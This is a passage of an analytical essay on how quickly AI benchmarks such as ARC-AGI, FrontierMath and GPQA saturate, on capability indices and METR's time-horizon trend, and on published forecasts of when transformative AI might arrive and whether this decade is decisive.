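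The ARC-AGI tests, from the ARC Prize foundation, require almost no prior knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the foundation tried the puzzles on members of the public with no training, and that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 83.3%, according to IntuitionLabs, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% that November.

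ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and loses marks for using more moves than people needed. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. The best AI systems scored under 1% when the test was released.

Their scores since then depend heavily on how the tester connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figures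 for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as 70.3% and 100%.

The standard setup compares companies more fairly, while the adapted one is closer to how customers use the model. The gap suggests that some of the very low early scores reflected poor memory as much as poor reasoning. But even in the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, to 62.7% for Astra in September.

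### Why fast saturation says little about speed

A test measures progress only while models score between 0% and 100%. How long they stay in that range depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If most questions are about equally hard, a small improvement takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. Scores can then rise quickly from 5% to 95% even though AI is improving at a steady rate.

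Benchmark makers also choose how hard a test is for current models. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer, which guaranteed low scores at launch. ARC Prize builds each new version of its benchmark around tasks that current AI does badly. These choices partly explain why scores start low and then climb steeply.

Companies can also train for a test, and its questions can leak. Leaks are a particular concern with FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for it and has exclusive access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checks for a leak using material that Epoch AI had kept back. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen. Neither difference was statistically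 significant, and the Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what a leak would produce. These results make a large leak unlikely, but they can't rule out that companies train hard on maths problems with checkable answers because the tests contain that kind of problem.

Scoring conventions can affect a benchmark score as much as the model does. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Vals AI's run of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5's score fell from 93% to 56% when safety refusals were counted as wrong answers. The model's knowledge of science was the same under both scoring rules.

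### Why repeated saturation is still evidence

None of these points explains why benchmarks keep saturating so quickly. Their designers want them to last, know about leaks and narrow difficulty ranges, and have tried very different kinds of problem. One saturated test might have been badly designed, but it is harder to say that of a series covering graduate science, research mathematics, grid puzzles and unfamiliar games.

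Some benchmark makers' expectations were also wrong. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize thought that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more moves than a person. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Forecasters also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year, but AI reached that level in about four months. Part of the error may have come from traders allowing for the faulty problems, which Epoch AI announced in May, rather than from misjudging AI.

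Leaks are an even weaker explanation for the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores. Entrants in ARC Prize's annual competition submit programs that can run offline, and the foundation scores them on puzzles it has never released. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

AI has also proved results that could not have come from a leaked answer key, because nobody knew the answers. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that to 240. GPT-6 Astra has since helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. These results don't show how fast AI is progressing, though, because nobody keeps a list of the open problems that AI has tried and failed to solve.

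Rapid saturation does not establish that the gains carry over to work without a clear right answer. Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) that many people in the industry had hoped training on maths and code would make models better at messier jobs, such as organising an event, but that during 2025 it mostly didn't. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Astra's ARC-AGI result impressive but predicted plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize called Astra a step change, but it noted that its own games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it declined to call the model artificial general intelligence.

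### Putting the tests on one scale

To measure speed over several years, researchers need to combine tests, because each one is informative for such a short time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, do this with item-response theory, the branch of exam statistics that METR also adapted. They give every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assume that

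expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* scores 50%, and the slope *α* sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Fitting the curve to all the known scores at once gives estimates of *C*, *D* and *α*.

We can compare two models even if they never took the same test. Suppose every slope is 1 and model A scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. On the curve, a score of 88% puts a model two units above a test's difficulty and 27% puts it one unit below, so the hard test is three units harder. If model B scores 50% on the hard test, it is one unit better than A and should score about 95% on the easy test, which it has not taken.

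Under the formula, raising a score from 5% to 95% takes 5.9 ÷ *α* units of capability, where *α* is the test's slope. If AI improves by one unit a year, a test with a slope of 1 takes almost six years to saturate, and a test with a slope of 4 takes about eighteen months.

Epoch AI publishes a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models and draws on 59 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2. Epoch AI sets the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call a model that scores 160 "7% better" than GPT-5. But Epoch AI maintains that the scale is linear, and that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

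### The acceleration since 2024

Epoch AI first reported an acceleration after extending the index back to late 2021. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Scores from before 2023 were very uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later ran a more careful test on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined maths score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, using only data up to a cutoff date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, moved the cutoff forward, and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a curve merely because it is flexible enough to fit past data.

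On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the analysts could not determine the growth rate precisely. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that scores on its index rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The trend line for reasoning models also starts almost 5 points higher, which equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, close to METR's own figure of 131 days since 2023.

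That striking agreement is not independent confirmation, because the exchange rate came from comparing the two measures, and the same companies' efforts in maths and programming drive both. Epoch AI warns that all three of the accelerating measures lean towards those fields, where reinforcement learning works best.

### Lewis: no scale has equal units

Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, made a more basic objection in August 2026. Words such as "exponential" and "accelerating" are meaningful only on a scale with equal units. Temperature has such a scale, since the step from 20°C to 30°C is the same size as the step from 30°C to 40°C, but Lewis argued that AI capability does not. A pupil who gets six out of ten in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

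The same progress can look steady or accelerating depending on the units. If task horizons go from one hour to two, four and eight at equal intervals, progress speeds up when plotted in hours, with gains of one, two and four, but is steady when plotted in doublings. Lewis thought this accounted for most of the difference between METR's upward curve and the much straighter line of Epoch AI's index.

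In his view, statistics don't justify treating the index's units as equal, because that equality comes from the assumed S-curve. The formula makes the step from 27% to 50% worth one unit, but other curves can fit benchmark scores about as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark can have its own curve shape, the data show only which models are better, not by how much. He found that the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. A ranking would be a poor measure of the speed of progress, since a company could make it rise faster by splitting one release into several.

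Lewis also offered an explanation for the acceleration of 2024. Reasoning models appeared that year, along with many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. The new benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, so adding them may have weighted the whole scale towards what the new models do well. On this account, the two measures agree because METR's suite has a similar flaw, in that it combines one-step questions with longer tasks. A small gain in reliability per step becomes a large gain over a long task, so steady progress would appear to speed up as models moved from the one-step questions to the longer tasks.

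Lewis also argued that an exponential rise in time horizons may reflect only a steady rise in ability, because people take exponentially longer as problems get harder for them. The horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so if hours measured capability, that step would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. He took this as a sign that hours are the wrong unit.

### Hours as an outside anchor

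Much of this seems right. There is probably no fact about whether AI became "twice as capable" in 2026, and it is a mistake to read an exponential curve as exponentially growing intelligence. But the arrival premise doesn't depend on that reading. It concerns when AI will be able to do particular things, such as carry out a research project that takes a person a month, and stretching or squeezing the scale can't change that date.

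Human time is a useful measure because it comes from outside AI, and Lewis accepts that it has a true zero and real multiples. He points out that a task has no fixed length, since a more capable person finishes it sooner. But this changes the doubling time only if more capable people's advantage varies with the length of the task, as Nathan Witkin suspects it does. The claim that horizons double every few months is therefore about hours, and later results can contradict it whatever intelligence turns out to be.

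Forecasters still have to choose a curve to extend, and Jonas Moss's four curves showed how much a forecast can depend on that choice. This is ordinary uncertainty about the future, which new data will reduce. But no amount of data would settle whether the step from 140 to 150 on Epoch AI's index is "really" as big as the step from 150 to 160.

The acceleration is harder to defend. A fixed change of scale can turn a straight line into a smooth curve, but it doesn't easily produce a bend in 2024 on three separate measures. Lewis's account requires the tests to have changed at about that time, and the index's tests did. The best check would be a measure whose content never changed. WeirdML comes closest, and its straight line fits his account. Epoch AI offers other explanations for that line. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which companies haven't trained their models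 for, and it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Both accounts fit the evidence so far, so the exact ratio of 14 points to 6 deserves little weight.

The bend may matter less for dating transformative AI than one would expect from the argument over it. A forecaster extending METR's trend needs to know how fast horizons are growing now, on long tasks with many steps. If Lewis is right about the join in METR's suite, the slow growth before 2024 came largely from a different kind of question, so it gives no reason to expect a return to seven-month doublings. If the acceleration is real, it followed a change in how companies train and run their models, and it could fade once they have exhausted the gains from that change.

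## Published arguments: how measured trends became the case for a decisive decade

Between 2021 and 2026, the writers who made the case for a decisive period moved from comparing computers with brains to citing charts of what AI could already do. But their argument still depends on growth in computing power, more than is apparent from those charts.

### The chart Karnofsky would not draw

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Karnofsky considered forecasting from trends in AI capability. He imagined an AI that passed a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to a PhD and Nobel-worthy research. If that happened steadily over decades, anyone could work out when AI would reach the Nobel level. He wrote that it would be "polite" of AI to advance like this, but he didn't count on it, because computers had beaten the best human chess players long before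 they could reliably tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats.

Karnofsky also pictured AI that could do anything a person can do in one second, then anything a person can do in ten seconds. This is close to what METR later measured, but he thought forecasting from it might be just as confusing. The AI researchers he knew disagreed completely about which results were impressive, and he couldn't think of a vertical axis for the chart "that wouldn't be fiercely debated between experts".

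So Karnofsky looked for something other than capability that was rising steadily. Water at 150° Fahrenheit doesn't bubble, but people can predict that it will if they know it is getting hotter and boils at 212°. Karnofsky similarly used the computing power that developers could afford as the rising quantity, and biological anchors to estimate the threshold it had to reach.

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky compared this method with several other kinds of evidence, none of which tracked what AI could do. A 2017 survey of AI researchers implied a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2060. An estimate based only on how long and how hard people had been trying to build it gave a 13% chance by the same year. A projection from economic history suggested that the world economy would grow by more than 30% a year at some point between 2043 and 2065.

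### School years and straight lines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on a safety team at OpenAI, used almost exactly the scale that Karnofsky had given up on. Aschenbrenner (2024) compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student in *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*. The essay series is subtitled "The Decade Ahead", and he expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that decade.

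His opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues from past trends. The computing power used to train leading models had roughly tripled each year, and better algorithms had added a similar yearly gain in effective compute. Developers had also found ways of "unhobbling" models, such as giving them tools, to make more use of abilities they already had. In four years, these gains had taken models from a preschooler's level to a high-school student's. A similar jump by 2027, with another 100,000-fold rise in effective compute, could plausibly produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job. Believing this, he wrote, "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He called such a model artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that usually means AI able to do almost all intellectual work at least as well as people.

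The straight lines describe inputs, and the two annual trends multiply to a 10,000-fold increase over four years. Reaching 100,000-fold would require chips or algorithms to improve faster than their trend. Translating computing power into ability then depends on the comparison with schoolchildren, which Aschenbrenner admitted was highly imperfect. The growth of computing power does not show that the gap in ability between a high-school student and a researcher is the same as the gap between a preschooler and a high-school student.

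Benchmarks supported Aschenbrenner's argument, but his date of 2027 came from computing power. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of the problems in MATH, a set of questions from high-school competitions. By mid-2022 they solved 50%, above the top of the range that professional forecasters had predicted. When the best score on the science questions in GPQA was about 60%, Aschenbrenner correctly expected models to master them within a generation or two. This record made his trendlines harder to dismiss. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, put "Trust the trendlines" first in its list of takeaways and warned that he relied on "lots of speculation and projection".

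### Counting artificial researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse also open with how much AI had improved since 2019, but their main argument relies on an estimate of how much research all the world's AI systems could do together, rather than on any test. Each year, running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models. Together, these give at least 25 times as much AI research effort each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%.

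Suppose AI and human researchers one day contribute equally, with one unit of effort each. A year later, AI contributes 25 units and people still contribute about one, so the total has risen from 2 to 26. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in under a decade. The growth rates determine how fast research speeds up after AI matches human effort, but not when that happens.

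Writers in 2021 used comparisons with the brain to estimate when AI would arrive, but MacAskill and Moorhouse use one in a footnote to help show how far AI could go afterwards. They cite Cotra's estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while the person is growing up, and argue from it that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do and so have a lot of room to improve.

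MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had "really changed" his view since 2020 of when human-level AI might come, and that he now took the possibility of its arrival in three to five years quite seriously. He gave recent progress in AI as one reason for turning to the subject.

### METR's graph reaches the public

METR published its time-horizon graph in March 2025, the same month as MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. Nguyen and Fithian describe how quickly the graph spread. In October 2025, an opinion piece in the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire", and in April 2026 the newspaper compared the graph to Moore's law. Nguyen and Fithian also credit the graph with helping to start a campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and US Senator Bernie Sanders.

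The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared METR's graph to the Keeling Curve, the long record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and hoped it could guide AI policy in the same way. But to predict warming from carbon dioxide readings, scientists also needed to know how the gas traps heat. METR's graph is a good record, but researchers have no comparable theory of how a longer time horizon changes the economy, or even how much it speeds up AI research.

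### What the measured trends replaced

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, written for 80,000 Hours by Benjamin Todd, one of the charity's founders, has the most complete mixture of old and new evidence. He first published it in March 2025 as "The case for AGI by 2030" and updated it in October 2026. The current version opens with predictions from the heads of AI companies, explains what has driven progress, and then extends two measured trends.

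One trend is METR's task horizon. Todd writes that models can do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and that extending progress since 2024 leads to month-long tasks in 2028. The arithmetic works, since going from three hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 5.8 doublings, or just under two years at four months each. The other trend is revenue. Leading AI companies together earn about $100 billion a year, and this has more than tripled each year since 2022. At threefold growth, it would reach $10 trillion in a little over four years. Todd thinks AI earning that much, nearly a tenth of the world economy today, would probably be close to AGI.

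Biological anchors appear only in his list of further reading, as a method that was "popular several years ago".

| Work | What is growing | What marks the arrival of very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Affordable computing power | Enough computation to match a brain, or evolution |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Effective compute | A jump as large as from GPT-2 to GPT-4 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | Computing power, efficiency and the number of AI systems | AI research effort equal to that of all human researchers |
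| Todd, 2026 | Task length, revenue and computing power | Tasks lasting months, or revenue of $10 trillion |

Measured trends therefore replaced only part of the theoretical estimates. Forecasters still use computing power, but they have replaced the threshold that Cotra derived from biology with ones that are easier to observe, such as an AI that can do month-long tasks or one that earns $10 trillion. The trends in task length and earnings cannot establish that such an AI would be transformative, so forecasters still have to judge that.

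### Todd's argument for the years before 2030

Todd also has an argument for why this period matters more than the ones after it:

1. If current trends continue, AI will be able to do much of the work of AI research by about 2030.
2. The money, chips, electricity and researchers behind those trends can't keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030.
3. So by about then, either AI starts to sustain its own progress, by paying for more chips and doing research, or progress slows.
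4. AGI is therefore more likely to arrive in the years before about 2030 than in an equal number of years afterwards, which makes those years unusually important.

Todd's case for a decisive decade depends on the limit on inputs, because it gives a reason for the trend to end. An exponential trend grows at the same rate every year, so extrapolating METR's trend can give a date for month-long tasks but can't show that the years before that date matter more than others.

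Todd himself gives a strong case against AI doing research by 2030. AI may become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at vague ones that depend on a lot of context, because developers can't easily check the answers and so can't easily train for them. If coding is half of an engineer's work and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's total output rises only about 1.8-fold. Todd replies that AI is also improving at messier work, and that researchers have found a new source of progress every year or two. The second point extrapolates from only a few cases. But Todd has been too cautious before. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and AI had practically mastered it by September.

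Others also expect the inputs to stop growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger data centres take longer to build. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. Todd's 2025 version also put the bottlenecks at around 2030, so the predicted limit hasn't moved later since then.

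Those two outcomes may not be the only ones. AI could earn enough to pay for many more chips and power plants without doing much research, and Todd accepts that trillions of dollars in revenue might overcome those bottlenecks. AI could also help with research without starting a lasting acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this second possibility to the photocopier. The first successful model, in 1959, presumably helped its makers develop the next one a little faster, but the effect died out almost at once. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double software performance. They think the odds that this condition holds are roughly even.

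**Does a slowdown make the earlier years decisive?** Todd's probabilities suggest a weaker conclusion than his argument does. He gives about 40% to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that reaches it before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the first period runs to the end of 2029, the probability averages about 12 percentage points a year in that period and 5 a year over the following six years, which looks like a steep fall.

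But if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the fast scenario will have been ruled out. Todd places half of the remaining 60% probability in the next six years, which works out to a chance of about 11% in each of those years, compared with about 15% a year before 2030. On these figures, the first half of the 2030s would then be nearly as important as the late 2020s. Todd calls his numbers very rough and says they can move by 25 points from one day to the next, so the comparison shows only how much the conclusion depends on them. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a much sharper change. If it takes until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in the computing power used for models' initial training, failing to reach AGI by 2030 could mean waiting decades.

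A slowdown would mostly delay the decisive period. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect their accelerated decade to begin once AI can substitute for human researchers, even if computing power stops growing soon. That point could come in 2029 or 2045.

Todd also writes, "Either way, the next few years are when we'll find out." That is probably true, but people could find out which future is coming without being able to change it.

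### From a date to a decisive decade

A forecast date for transformative AI is relevant only to the arrival premise. Someone in 1940 who correctly predicted an atomic bomb by 1945 would still not have known whether governments would use such bombs freely, ban them or keep them in reserve, or whether anything people did in 1940 could affect the outcome.

The writers who say most about the persistence and leverage premises support them with other evidence. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give whichever country had it a decisive military advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe mechanisms for lock-in, and also argue that people can't leave all the hard decisions to later AI systems, because some of the problems will arrive before those systems do and institutions take years to change. These arguments are reasonable, but an extra year of METR data doesn't strengthen them.

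Supporters can reply that early arrival still makes action more urgent. Suppose someone thinks that transformative AI, if it came by 2035, would have a 10% chance of causing lasting effects that people today could change. If they also put the chance of arrival by 2035 at 10%, the chance of both is 1%. If they then raise the chance of arrival to 50% because of new trends, which is still below Todd's estimate, the combined chance rises to 5% without any new evidence about persistence or leverage.

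Preparation also takes time. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate won't help if governments start two years before they need it. If they start now and AI doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have lost fairly little.

This reply is right and justifies a good deal of work on AI now, but it doesn't show that the decade is decisive. In the example, there is still a 95% chance that at least one condition fails. The 5% figure also depends on people having as much influence if AI arrives early as they would if it arrived late. If a shorter warning halves their chance of changing the outcome, the total falls to 2.5%.

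### When capability is not impact

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the argument goes wrong at an earlier step, when it infers AI's effects from its capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they accept that AI may eventually transform the economy. But they distinguish inventing better AI methods from turning them into products, getting people to use those products, and reorganising work around them. A company can release a better model every few months, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to test it, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for its mistakes. They therefore expect the biggest effects to take decades, however fast the models improve.

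They also argue that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. An AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Cotra, Narayanan said his group was trying to measure reliability separately from capability. Cotra asked whether he would change his mind if a small team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell. She would treat such an agent as an early look at the future, but it would be much weaker evidence for someone who thinks adoption is the slow part.

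If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, time horizons could keep doubling until 2030 and the decade could still turn out fairly ordinary.

The best answer to objections based on these delays is that AI companies face few of them when they use AI in their own research. They don't have to wait for regulators to approve it or hospitals to adopt it, and the work is largely the coding and mathematics that AI does best. Todd makes this argument, which holds only if research inside a few companies can advance AI a long way without help from the wider economy. He lists two reasons to doubt that: innovation may depend on people learning by doing throughout the economy, and AI may need years of data from real use.

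Revenue is also relevant to the dispute because it measures adoption directly. Customers have taken up AI faster than a simple account of slow adoption would predict. But revenue of $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world economy, so it is better evidence of how fast adoption has been than of how much has changed.

### Who has the burden of proof?

In April 2025, a sceptic could make a strong case against AGI by 2030. Every leading model scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that ordinary people can solve. Chatbots made simple errors about the order of events. Many experts expected AGI to take several more decades, share prices didn't seem to reflect it, and AI had little visible effect on productivity.

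AI systems have since solved almost all of those puzzles. Sceptics have lost one of their clearest examples, but they haven't changed their standard, since they had said in advance that even a perfect score wouldn't demonstrate AGI. Their economic arguments have held up better because no benchmark result can refute them.

Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argued that cautious people should now change sides. Those who distrust long theoretical arguments and prefer clear trends had good reason to dismiss early dates when the main evidence was biological anchors. Capability and revenue are now both rising quickly, so very long timelines require that growth to slow dramatically, and Schubert thinks those who predict a slowdown bear the burden of proof. He gives less weight to a survey in which economists expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, even if AI outperformed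 top human researchers by 2030, because he suspects many of them hadn't fully taken in what that scenario would mean.

Yarrow Bouchard, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, called extrapolation without a causal explanation "mysticism". *The Economist* once made fun of such extrapolation by working out when the first 14-bladed razor would go on sale. Investors can't predict a share price by extending last year's trend. AI companies could also earn a great deal from useful but narrow products that never lead to AGI.

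Bouchard is right that a trend needs a cause. Both Karnofsky and Todd compare AI to the first weeks of COVID-19, when there were few cases but the number was growing exponentially. People could trust forecasts of that growth because they knew how a virus spreads, which is also how they knew the growth would eventually stop.

AI's growth has known causes too, mainly computing power, better algorithms and reinforcement learning. They should keep the trends going for a few years, so anyone who expects an early halt needs to explain why. But if Todd is right about the inputs, those causes weaken after about 2030, and anyone who expects the trends to continue beyond then needs to explain how.

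Schubert's argument is also about whether human-level AI might arrive within the next few decades. A sceptic who accepted that it might could still ask what makes this particular decade decisive, and MacAskill's low starting odds would still apply to the claim that it is.

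## Extrapolated forecasts: from a doubling time to a date

Anyone who expects the time-horizon trend to continue can turn it into a date with one line of arithmetic:

months until the target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A month of full-time work is 167 hours, nearly 14 times as long, so reaching it takes 3.8 doublings. At METR's original rate of seven months per doubling, that takes 27 months, until spring 2028. At METR's latest rate of 3.6 months, it takes 14 months, until spring 2027. Reaching a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings from the same 12-hour starting point.

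| Target | Doublings | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 3.8 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2027 |
| Work-year | 7.4 | Mid-2030 | Spring 2028 |
| Work-month, if real work is 33 times harder | 8.8 | Spring 2031 | Autumn 2028 |
| Work-year, if real work is 33 times harder | 12.4 | Spring 2033 | Late 2029 |

The figure of 33 comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares horizons projected from benchmarks with OpenAI's records of its own work, at 80% reliability. A 33-fold gap adds five doublings, whether the target is a work-month or a work-year. This delays the target by about three years at the slow rate and 18 months at the fast one.

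An error in the doubling time shifts distant dates more than near ones. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months delays the date in the first row of the table by 13 months and that in the last row by three and a half years.

Naam argues that the gap between horizons on tests and on real work is growing, which would have the same effect as an error in the doubling time. If the gap doubles once a year and test horizons double 3.3 times a year (the fast rate), horizons on real work double only 2.3 times a year, or once every 5.1 months. AI would then reach real month-long tasks in late 2029 instead of autumn 2028. If the gap doubled as fast as METR's test horizons, horizons on real work would not grow.

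Even the latest date in the table, 2033, is within ten years of the starting point. An error in the level of the trend would therefore have to be much larger than 33-fold to push year-long tasks beyond that ten-year period on its own. Without an error that large, a later date would require growth to slow or the gap to keep widening.

The growth rate is also the easiest part to get wrong from a short run of data. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue had been growing at an annual rate of 8,400% for five and a half months. If that continued, the company's revenue would equal current world GDP by early 2028. Nobody expects this, so forecasters need to justify their choice of curve.

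### AI 2027 and the curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of this kind, is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its coding early in 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, published the forecast.

*AI 2027* uses 2027 because its writers considered it the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one. Someone can give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think the AI in the scenario will probably arrive after 2029. Such a forecast has a long tail of later dates because, as the AI Futures Project told a reader, computing power and research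 staff grow more slowly further into the future, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

The dates came partly from a timelines model by Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Nikola Jurkovic. The model forecast when AI would reach the "superhuman coder" milestone, which is slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder. AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One method extrapolated METR's time-horizon trend to the length they thought a superhuman coder would need. Another started from the predicted date when AI would master RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, and added time for each remaining difference between a benchmark and a real job.

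In the horizon method, a large share of the probability went to growth faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, at which point the projected horizon is infinite.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, argues that this curve has little support from either data or theory. In titotal's view, the scenario went viral partly because five research appendices and a set of simulations made it look rigorous. The curve also makes the forecast strangely insensitive to what AI can already do. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours and a four-month doubling time, it reaches a work-year in 22 months. Starting from a twenty-fifth of a second, about a million times less,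 it takes 38 months. On an ordinary exponential with a fixed four-month doubling time, the lower starting point would add more than six and a half years.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he defended its general shape. An AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so if AI ever reaches that point, the doubling time must shorten along the way. The model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes nobody had found yet. He wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), that 2030 now looked closer to right.

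Lifland's argument shows that the curve has to bend upwards before AI reaches full human generality. It doesn't show that the bend has started or that 10% is the right amount, and titotal's objection is strongest against a model that assumes both.

### Where would the curve bend?

Ryan Greenblatt accepts that growth will eventually be faster than exponential but expects the change to matter mainly after AI can do month-long tasks at 80% reliability. He gave three reasons in a footnote to his August 2025 forecast. First, a plain exponential still fitted the data well after many doublings. Second, people seem to need new skills to go from a day's work to a few months' work, but few to go from months to years. Third, he expected AI to become fully general at longer task lengths than people do.

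Greenblatt put the chance of early acceleration strong enough to halve his expected doubling time at 10 to 15%, and he thought Kokotajlo would say 35%. Neither number came from a calculation, although the difference between them greatly affects the chance of very early dates.

Cotra made a more concrete argument for a bend at a few weeks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a company would nearly always split a project of several person-years among a team. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some acting as managers who assign the work. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody has to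 understand the whole might take two months. One of her colleagues suggested measuring very long tasks by how long they would take a large team instead of one person.

Forecasters who expect growth to slow look at its causes. The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to companies rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, which can't go on once that share is large. It therefore expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November 2026 estimate was still tenfold a year. Limits on money, chips and electricity could slow growth later.

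These three views give very different dates for a work-year, even if everyone agrees that the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and was doubling every four months:

| Shape of the curve | Work-year | Work-year, if real work is 33 times harder |
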